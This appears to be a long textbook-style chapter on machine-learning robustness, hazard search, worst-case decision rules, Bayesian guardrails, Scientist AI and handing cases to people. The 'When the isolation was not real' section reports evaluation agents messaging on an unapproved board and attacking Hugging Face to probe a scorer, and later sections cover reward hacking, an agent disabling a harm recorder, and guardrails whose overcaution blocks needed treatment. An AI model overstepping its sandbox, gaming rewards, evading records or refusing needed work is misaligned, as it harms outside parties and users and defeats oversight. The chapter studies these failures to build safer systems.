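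D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out error. These models may behave differently on other data. The researchers retrained production-grade systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Held-out accuracy stayed about the same, but performance on stress tests varied in every application. The stress tests compared subgroups of patients or users, used data from a different source, or altered a single input to check whether the output changed as it should.

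D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where relying on the wrong pattern reduces training error. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so any model that minimised error on those records would use it. An ensemble can expose underspecification if its members learn different patterns, but they are all likely to use the ink.

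If underspecification leaves good and bad models with equal scores on held-out data, developers can insist on a good one without losing accuracy, but they first have to know which behaviour to test for.

### Do causal inputs hold up in new places?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt found no accuracy advantage in restricting models to causal features, which are expected to stay predictive when circumstances change. They trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others, in 16 prediction tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than the causal models, both in the settings used for training and in new ones. Accuracy also fell at least as much for the causal models in the new settings.

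The restriction removed a lot of information. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classified only five of 7,491 features as clearly causal. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causes, but high blood pressure as a consequence. Leaving out a disease's consequences makes it harder to predict, just as ignoring them would make it harder for a doctor to diagnose.

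Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the test did not match the theory. In the three datasets they examined, many of the features labelled causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, which suggests wrong labels or unmeasured common causes. Many non-causal features were stable, so using them helped. They also constructed a case where the causal model wins:

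$$y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $r$ holds the non-causal ones. In training, $s = 1$. In use, $s$ either stays at 1 or becomes −1, which reverses the relation between $r$ and the outcome.

Let $B$ be the variance of $b^{\top}r$, and suppose that $r$ averages zero and is independent of $x$. With plenty of data, the mean squared errors are:

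| Model | Relation holds | Relation reverses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal feature only | $1 + B$ | $1 + B$ |
| All features | $1$ | $1 + 4B$ |

The causal model has the same error whether or not the relation reverses, so its developers don't need to know which will happen. When the relation holds, however, its error is $B$ higher than that of the model with all features. If the probability of a reversal is $p$, the model with all features has an expected error of $1 + 4pB$, which is lower than the causal model's if $p$ is below 25%. This is the same kind of choice as the one between models A and B, and someone who can't assign a value to $p$ can't make it by comparing expected errors.

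Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory. They say its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, and that people who recommend causal methods should now produce real datasets where those methods succeed. That seems fair, though a benchmark made of past shifts will contain few sudden reversals, which are the cases the causal model protects against.

A small amount of labelled data from the new setting can help developers choose. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied linear models where the developers have several candidate sets of stable features but don't know which is best. To pick reliably, they need a number of labelled cases roughly proportional to

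$$\frac{\log(\text{number of candidates})}{\text{gap in error between them}} .$$

Halving the gap doubles the number of cases required. With fewer cases, no algorithm can choose reliably, even with unlimited data from the old setting. Large shifts create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different from the old one.

### Does training for robustness beat ordinary training?

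A less restrictive approach keeps all the inputs and changes the training method. Developers collect data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same objects, and train the model to rely on patterns that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain.

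Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a benchmark called DomainBed to compare domain generalization methods fairly. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the hidden one. Across seven image datasets and 45,900 networks, none of the eight specialised methods beat the average accuracy of carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

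In Colored MNIST, the relationship between colour and a digit's label differs in each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that invariant risk minimization (IRM) outperformed ordinary training on this dataset only when they chose the settings using data from the hidden domain, which would not be available for an unforeseen shift. With that data, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. When they chose the settings using only the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

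Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for systems that combine signals such as video, sound and text. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and concluded that specialised methods improve only marginally on ordinary training, and that none wins consistently. Their own results look somewhat better than that. A method called MOOSA, which adds exercises such as reconstructing one signal from another, had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten main comparisons with several training domains. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 8.3 points, although eight of the ten comparisons reuse the same two datasets. Four of them appear below, with the accuracy of a model trained on the hidden domain itself for reference:

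| Task | Ordinary training | MOOSA | Trained on the hidden domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in different kitchens | 63.0% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Eight points matter to someone who maintains motors, but even with MOOSA, more than a fifth of the diagnoses were wrong in conditions the model hadn't seen. Data from those conditions almost eliminated the errors. Another method, MBCD, came first in some of the kitchen comparisons and last on the motors, so a method's success on one task is not a good reason to choose it for another.

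Other recent results are mixed. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a newer method scored 87.3% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training and 81.1% for IRM. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) claims average gains of 2.1 to 4.2 points for its own causal method on three datasets, while IRM performed about as well as ordinary training. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes ensembles and averages of several networks' weights as generally better than ordinary training, though these require training many models.

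In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of 384 runs, one specialised method scored 0.8 to 3.0 points below ordinary training on all four datasets. The main statistical test gave $p = 0.125$, so the study reports no significant difference. That is the smallest value a two-sided test of this type can give with four datasets, because four results all point the same way by chance in two cases out of 16. Many comparisons in this field use similarly few datasets.

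The choice of starting model seems to matter more than any of these methods. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), ordinary training of a large version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web, reached 98.6% on PACS. This equals the best published score, and DomainBed reported 85.7% for ordinary training. The difference probably overstates the gain in robustness, since CLIP has very likely seen cartoons and sketches already. Broad pretraining makes many more situations familiar to a model, but it also makes it harder for developers to tell which ones remain unfamiliar.

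Every training method needs an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that if the new domain may differ in any way, no model's performance there can be guaranteed. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, each method assumes a different kind of stability, and developers can't test that assumption beforehand.

### What reading can exclude in a large model

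Nobody can read a large neural network the way the IBM team read its rules. Researchers can produce explanations of individual outputs, such as by marking the parts of an image that influenced a prediction or finding the training examples behind it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government, compares these explanations to debuggers for data. They can reveal that a model relies on a scanner's mark, but they take a lot of labour.

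Explanations can help developers find a hazard, and the developers can then change the data and train again. But explanations can't show that no other hazard is present, because people look at only a small share of the outputs.

Formal verification would do better, since it proves that a network has some property for every input in a defined range. But according to the National Academies, researchers still benchmark the leading methods on small images, and existing methods can't scale enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Researchers also usually prove a narrow property, such as that small changes to pixels don't affect the output, which gives little assurance about how the network will handle images with fog or snow.

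Inherently safe design is more realistic for the system around a large model than for the model itself. An agent with no way to send email can't send a harmful one, whatever its network has learned. This protection depends on the developers being right that the agent has no way to send email.

### When the isolation was not real

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

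OpenAI's technical report and press accounts date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April.

The developers already treated hacking as a hazard, since they were testing for it, but they were wrong about the test setting. Even a carefully measured score from such an evaluation would not have shown that the agents' targets might be real. Isolation may still be a useful safeguard, but these incidents show that it can fail in its own ways and that somebody has to check it separately from the agents it contains.

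### Searching beyond the list

In structured hazard analysis, the traditional engineering approach, analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and trace what would follow. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend simulating control failures, noisy sensors and wrong commands from inexperienced surgeons to check whether the system still makes safe decisions. The National Academies' report recommends combining such an analysis of the setting with a study of how the collected data vary. Comparing the two can show where more data are needed, for example in weather that the analysts listed but the cameras never recorded.

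Another approach is to pay people to find a model's confident errors. In the game *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked online workers for web pages that a classifier would misjudge, and paid them more the more confident the classifier was in its mistake. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that chooses which predictions to check. It groups confident predictions by similarity, has a person check a few from each group, and selects more from groups where errors turn up. The algorithm can find errors only in cases the developers have already collected, whereas the online workers could submit new ones.

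Neither search measures how often the model fails in use. The players are trying to fool the model, so even if they succeed in 20 of 100 attempts, it may be wrong on far fewer than 20% of ordinary pages.

Staged release gives a system to a few users first. Suppose a hazard causes harm once in 10,000 uses. A first stage of 1,000 uses has just under a 10% chance of revealing it. By 100,000 uses, we would expect about ten harms. Staged release is therefore good at limiting the damage from common hazards, but rare ones are likely to appear only once many people are using the system.

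Audits and incident reports are procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that publishing a system's code isn't enough for an audit, because the system's behaviour also depends on its training data. They recommend publishing the training data too, though companies often resist this when the data are their product. They also recommend software that warns operators about mistakes in setting up training and evaluation, since many operators are not specialists.

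Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 14 years of adverse events in robotic surgery reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. Incidents often combined a faulty instrument, an action by the surgeon and the patient's medical history, and they happened even though the robots had fail-safe mechanisms. An analysis that considered one part at a time could easily miss such combinations. They appear in the reports only after something has gone wrong, so the first patients are exposed to the hazard before anyone has identified it.

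### Does a search find only what it looks for?

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that every analysis depends on a choice of variables and categories that can't be checked from within the analysis. The error bars don't account for anything left out. His examples include financial models before 2008, which left out the possibility of mortgages failing together across regions. Fauriat calls doubt about the choice itself ontological uncertainty and treats it as a third kind, next to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. He discloses that a language model generated the article's prose.

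On the definition used here, ontological uncertainty is part of epistemic uncertainty, since further study could reduce it. The separate name is still useful as a warning that none of the formulas for the model's uncertainty measures it.

The objection is strong against checklists and stress tests, because somebody has to think of a hazard before adding it. It is weaker against searches that only require people to recognise a problem when they see it, which is easier than predicting it. The IBM team didn't have to suspect the contracts before they read the rules, and a patient can report an injury without knowing its cause. These searches can still miss harms that nobody recognises, such as a slightly worse treatment for thousands of patients, none of whom has any reason to complain. Fauriat himself allows that new considerations can enter through another point of view or through exploration,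 which is an argument for using searchers who don't share the developers' assumptions.

### Estimating how many hazards remain

If new discoveries become rare, it is tempting to conclude that few hazards are left. Statisticians have a way to make this precise, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed and ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Suppose that reviewers sort 200 incident reports into kinds, and that 12 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next report will show a new kind is

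$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{reports}} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\% .$$

The prediction about birthdays that appear once in a language model's training text uses the same idea. If another six kinds appear exactly twice, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough lower bound on the number of kinds not yet seen:

$$\frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 12 .$$

Both estimates assume that future reports will come from the same process as past ones. A new user group, a new model, or a paid search in which people copy each other's successful tricks breaks this assumption. The estimates also depend on how finely the reviewers divide reports into kinds. If they merged the 12 kinds reported only once into three groups of four, no kind would appear exactly once, and the estimated chance of a new one would fall from 6% to zero without any change in the system.

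Neither estimate accounts for severity, so the missing 6% could be all minor faults or could include the worst accident. Both estimates also omit hazards that the search cannot reveal. If all 200 reports had come from tests that recorded only what agents did inside a supposedly isolated environment, an attack on an outside company would not have been counted.

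## Do cautious decision rules prevent harm?

No search finds every hazard, so developers often have to choose a model or an action without knowing which conditions it will face. They can pick an option that does tolerably well under every condition they consider plausible, even if another option does better on average.

### Choosing for the worst condition

Engineers build in reserves as a ratio or as a difference. A safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load its engineers designed it for, and a safety margin is the first minus the second. Varshney applies both ideas to machine learning. Let $R(h,s)$ be the risk of model $h$ under condition $s$, and let $R^*(s)$ be the lowest risk developers could achieve if they knew that $s$ would hold. They then choose the $h$ that minimises one of these:

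$$\max_s \frac{R(h,s)}{R^*(s)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_s \bigl(R(h,s)-R^*(s)\bigr).$$

Suppose condition 1 is a hospital's present scanner and condition 2 is a replacement it may buy.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Largest ratio | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 1% | 8% | 4 | 6 points |
| Model 2 | 3% | 4% | 3 | 2 points |
| Best achievable | 1% | 2% | | |

A developer who is 90% sure that the hospital will keep its scanner expects a risk of $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 8\% = 1.7\%$ from model 1 and 3.1% from model 2, so averaging favours model 1. Both worst-case rules favour model 2, because model 1's risk rises to 8% with the new scanner.

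The rules compare each model's risk with the best achievable risk because some conditions are hard for every model. If a faulty scanner gave every model a risk of at least 30%, a rule that minimised the highest risk would depend only on how the models performed on that scanner.

The ratio rule and the gap rule can also lead to different choices. If the best achievable risk in condition 1 were 0.5%, model 2's largest ratio would rise to 6, and the ratio rule would select model 1 instead, while the gap rule would still select model 2. When the best achievable risk is small, the ratio rule is very sensitive to errors in estimating it.

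Distributionally robust methods are a compromise between averaging and preparing for the worst condition. Developers specify a range of probabilities for the conditions, rather than exact figures, and minimise the highest expected risk within that range. In this example, model 1 has the lower expected risk whenever condition 1 has a probability above two-thirds. A developer who puts that probability between 80% and 95% should therefore choose model 1, and one who puts it between 60% and 95% should choose model 2.

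The National Academies recommend benchmarks of this kind, which would divide a task into scenarios, state how severe the harms in each could be, and require an acceptable risk across a range of probabilities. They also warn that a single robust model may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggest mixing models or switching between them during use. A system that could tell which scanner was in use could apply model 1 with the old scanner and model 2 with the new one, for risks of 1% and 4% respectively. Switching would not help with a scanner the system failed to recognise.

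### A guardrail built from several theories

Under the worst-case rules above, any listed condition can block an action, however unlikely the condition is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, which is a check that refuses an agent's proposed action if it seems too dangerous. Under this guardrail, only possibilities that fit the evidence can block an action.

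The guardrail starts with a set of theories about the world, each with a starting weight called its prior. Each theory assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

An AI system could estimate the probability of harm by taking a weighted average across theories. But if several theories fit the data equally well, and the correct one predicts harm while most of the others don't, the average may be far too low. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would avoid this, but then a single far-fetched theory could block every action.

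Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by weight and keep only the plausible ones. A theory stays if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. The guardrail refuses an action if any remaining theory gives it a harm probability above a limit $C$. Here is an example with four theories:

| Theory | Weight | Share of combined weight | Probability of harm |
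| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 0.60 | 100% | 0.1% |
| X | 0.30 | 33% | 1% |
| Y | 0.08 | 8% | 20% |
| Z | 0.02 | 2% | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the rule keeps only W and X, and the highest harm probability is 1%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05 adds Y and raises the maximum to 20%, and lowering it to 0.01 adds Z and raises the maximum to 90%. The weighted average harm probability is 3.8%. If the limit is 2%, averaging would rule out the action, but the rule meant to be cautious would allow it at $\alpha = 0.1$ because it excludes Y and Z.

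Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, which is Z in the example. They prove that, after enough data, that theory's harm probability will be at least as high as the true probability. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data required, and an agent's data are rarely independent, because its earlier actions affect what it observes.

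### When the guarantee is empty

The rule with $\alpha$ doesn't require independent data. Let $v^*$ be the true theory and $P(v^*)$ its starting weight. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{P(v^*)},$$

the true theory never drops out, so the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is never below the true one.

An unlucky run of observations can make the true theory look implausible, but the probability that its weight ever falls below a fraction $\delta$ of its starting value is at most $\delta$. In the proof, 1 divided by the weight behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. Such a share has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its starting price, because otherwise buying it and waiting for that price would be profitable on average. The true theory can drop out only if its weight falls below $\alpha$, so the probability that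 it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/P(v^*)$, where $P(v^*)$ is its starting weight.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, $P(v^*)$ is 1/1,024. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 89%. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the formula gives about −2%, which is no guarantee, since every probability is at least zero. The formula gives no guarantee whenever $\alpha$ is at least $P(v^*)$.

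With a million equally likely theories, $\alpha$ would have to be below one in a million. A theory 100,000 times less likely than the leading one could then block an action. Adding theories makes the true one more likely to be included, but it also forces developers to let less plausible ones block actions.

Even a strong guarantee applies only to the estimate of harm for each individual action, so harm can still build up over a run. If 25 actions each have an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does so is 93%.

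### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had a random list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent knew. Another list of ten zeros and ones was hidden from the agent, and an option's average payoff was the number of positions where both lists had a one. Each payoff also included random noise. The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely.

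If a payoff exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set this threshold near the average payoff they expected from the best option, so the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted at most 25 choices, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

The guardrail rarely blocked an action when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. Middle values performed much like the weighted average, and in some cases had lower rewards and more explosions. The simpler rule for independent data, whose assumptions this problem violates, was about as conservative as the rule with a low $\alpha$. A guardrail given the hidden list had almost no explosions at strict limits, but many when it allowed actions with up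 to a 10% chance of an explosion.

In a separate test without refusals, Bengio and colleagues compared the guardrail's estimates with the true harm probabilities. For larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates were too high far more often than the formula guaranteed. But for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, they were usually too low. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions. An average over all actions can therefore make a guardrail look reliable even if it underestimates the risk of the most dangerous ones.

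The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates in this experiment, a big advantage that a real guardrail might not have. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule to a weighted average with a strict limit.

Real guardrails also need reliable records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. They make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of data collected during that time can distinguish them. If an agent disables the recorder, the evidence will start to favour the wrong theory. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories stay in the set, and the guardrail could block the first attempt at tampering. This works only if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

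### Agents that avoid what has never happened

A guardrail needs a definition of harm, or data from which to learn one. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can avoid a disaster nobody has defined. The agent weights possible models of the world by how likely it thinks they are, then takes the most likely ones until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$ of the total (0.95, for example). It chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

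Suppose an event $E$, such as an explosion at a factory, has never happened. Cohen and Hutter imagine a trap model that predicts the same observations as the true model until $E$ happens, and no reward for the agent after that. Evidence therefore can't change the two models' relative weights before $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering the trap model. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or lets a mentor choose.

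The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. If $w(\mu)$ is the true model's starting weight and $c_E$ is the trap model's weight relative to it, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

This bound can also be uninformative. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, then $\beta$ must be above 0.99999 for the bound to be positive. If $\beta$ is 0.999999, the bound is 90%. Cohen and Hutter note that the true model's weight could become quite large if the mentor chooses every action for a period before the agent takes over.

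The agent doesn't need a description of $E$, but the guarantee covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor causes an explosion, the agent no longer has this reason to avoid another. The proof also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first explosion may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, if the two events' trap models have similar weights.

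Over time, the pessimistic agent's policy still becomes at least as valuable as its mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks for help approaches zero. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads always gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

These results concern an unlimited future, and Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up. They say the agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models. For modern AI systems, the agent is more useful as an explanation of how caution could work than as a design ready to build.

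### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Developers of language models have tried a form of pessimism that takes less compute. A reward model is a network trained on people's judgements to score answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model. If they optimise the scores too hard, the language model learns to produce answers that score highly but aren't good.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues scored answers with a group of reward models, using either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules largely prevented overoptimization when the researchers picked the best of many sampled answers. In reinforcement learning, where the scores guide further training, the rules reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original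 language model prevented it.

Here is how three reward models might score three answers, using a penalty of 0.1 times the variance:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct and plain | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Wrong, fools two models | 10, 10, 2 | 7.3 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Wrong, fools all three | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

Given only the first two answers, averaging picks the wrong one and both cautious rules pick the correct one. When the third answer is included, all three rules pick a wrong answer, because disagreement can't reveal a shared error.

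In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training. However, even separately pretrained models may share a mistake that comes from the people whose judgements they all learned.

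*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly examines whether whole safety strategies fail independently or together. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If they have exactly the same blind spot, the second safeguard adds nothing, and both will miss one in 100.

### Scientist AI

At LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, the guardrail has become part of a larger programme called Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into the ability to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, and want to limit the first two while making the system more intelligent. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Separate code, which people can inspect, determines how the system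 uses the estimate.

In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor first estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that such a system could in principle guard any agent, however its developers built it.

LawZero changes both the training data and the training process. If a company declares its product safe, the data record that the company made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor must separately estimate whether the claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this removes the incentive to imitate deceptive or self-preserving behaviour in human writing. Training also never rewards a prediction for the effects of its use, because that would create an incentive to give false estimates that change the outcome.

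The formal safety case comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. For a probability $p$, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

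Raising the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.3% increases the log-odds by about 1.1, and so does raising it from 10% to 25%. The guardrail therefore treats the two increases alike, although the second adds 75 times as much expected harm. This makes the rule strict about rare catastrophes, but developers may want an additional limit on the absolute increase for common harms.

The 2026 guardrail also uses the Predictor's overall estimate rather than that of the most pessimistic plausible theory. With theories W to Z, it would start from the weighted average of 3.8%. The design includes a margin for errors in computing this average, but it does not block an action just because an unlikely theory predicts harm.

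The main theorem concerns a Predictor that might be dangerous because it consistently understates harm. It gives the bound

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward them. But they acknowledge that the theorem follows by simple algebra once one accepts the limit on $C_{\text{bad}}$, and they don't estimate either number for a real system.

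The theorem also doesn't address much of the ignorance that concerns safety engineers. It doesn't cover unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power, and it doesn't prove that the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant hazards. There is also no finished algorithm for converting the training data. So far, the programme has made a clearer case that it can prevent deliberate deception by a Predictor than that it can protect against hazards neither the Predictor nor its developers have identified.

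### If the true theory is missing

All the Bayesian guarantees above assume that the true theory is in the set. The 2024 guardrail paper shows what can happen if it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories in the set give heads probabilities of 90% and 10%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. With four more heads than tails, the odds are 6,561 to 1. The weights never settle, because a fair coin keeps producing long runs in both directions.

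If tails means harm, the leading theory then gives a harm probability of 10%, although the true probability is 50%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the guardrail ignores the other theory and reports 10%. This error is not rare, because the chance of having at least four more heads than tails after 100 tosses is about 38%.

Defenders of the guardrail can reply that it needs only one remaining theory that is at least as pessimistic as the truth about the proposed action, even if that theory is wrong about other things. Bengio and colleagues also suggest looking for bounds based on partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe everything. But in the coin example, the evidence removed a theory that was pessimistic enough. A theory can also fit ordinary data better than its rivals while being badly wrong about a rare accident, because rare events have little influence on the overall fit.

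Another reply is to make the set of theories enormous. The Scientist AI design allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. But its suggested starting weights fall exponentially with length. If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. The true theory may therefore be in the set but have too little weight for a useful guarantee.

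### Who chooses the conditions?

Worst-case rules depend heavily on which cases are on the list. Suppose we add a third scanner to the hospital example, with a risk of 5% for model 1, 20% for model 2, and 4% at best. Model 2's largest ratio rises to 5 and its largest gap to 16 percentage points, while model 1's stay at 4 and 6 points. Both rules now favour model 1. Anyone who preferred one of the models could get it selected by choosing which scanners to list.

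Averaging also requires this choice, since leaving out the third scanner amounts to giving it a probability of zero. But averaging is less sensitive to a far-fetched addition. If the third scanner had a probability of 0.1%, it would barely affect the averages but would still determine the worst case.

Developers can make manipulation harder by settling the list of conditions before they know which model it favours, and by reporting whether adding or removing a condition changes which model they choose. Outsiders can then argue about a particular scanner, which is easier than arguing about a general claim that the model is robust. These steps don't help with conditions that nobody has listed.

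### When refusing does harm

A rule that refuses everything prevents all the harm an agent's actions could cause, but it makes the agent useless. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. In the bandit experiment, the most conservative guardrails lost most of the reward. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit overcaution as the first open problem for their guardrail.

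A guardrail that blocks every dangerous program will also block some harmless ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for any algorithm that decides whether a program may run, assuming that "dangerous" refers to what programs do and that some programs are dangerous while others aren't. It also proves that no finite list of forbidden programs can block all the dangerous ones.

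But this theorem covers every possible program, and developers can limit an agent to a much smaller set of actions. An agent that can only run ten database queries that people have checked doesn't need a guardrail that can assess arbitrary code. The theorem also doesn't establish how many harmless programs a safe guardrail must block, and that number could be small for the actions an agent needs.

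Refusing can also harm people directly. Suppose an agent may recommend treating a patient now or waiting, and two plausible theories give these probabilities of serious harm:

| | Theory A | Theory B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 5% | 1% |
| Wait | 3% | 20% |

A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 2% chance of harm will block the treatment because of theory A. If that means the patient waits, and nobody checks the risk of waiting, the patient may face a 20% risk instead of a 5% one.

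The rule that minimises the largest gap handles this case better if waiting is one of the options. Treatment is at most 2 percentage points worse than the better option, while waiting may be 19 points worse, so the rule selects treatment. The Scientist AI guardrail also compares releasing an answer with withholding it, but it does not account for harm that an answer would reduce, and its safety argument relies on the assumption that withholding is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. In medicine, this applies to any patient whose condition is getting worse.

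## When should a system abstain or hand over to a person?

A guardrail that blocks every risky treatment can leave a deteriorating patient waiting. Passing the case to a doctor instead may still get the patient treated in time, but it takes up the doctor's attention, and doctors make mistakes too. Machine learning researchers use the term "reject option" for a model's choice not to predict.

### Comparing two costs

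Let $c_e$ be the cost of a wrong prediction and $c_h$ the cost of handing over. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, predicting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$. Handing over is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,c_e > c_h, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c_h}{c_e}.$$

Under Chow's rule, a model hands a case to a person when the expected loss from its own errors is greater than the loss from a review. C. K. Chow derived the rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. If an error carries a loss of 20 and a doctor's review carries a loss of 1, the model should hand over every case in which its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

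Some errors are often worse than others. In the earlier example, missing a disease has a loss of 20 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.5. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$, the expected loss is $20p$ for withholding treatment and $1-p$ for treating. Both are above 0.5 only when $p$ is between 2.5% and 50%, so the system should hand over those patients.

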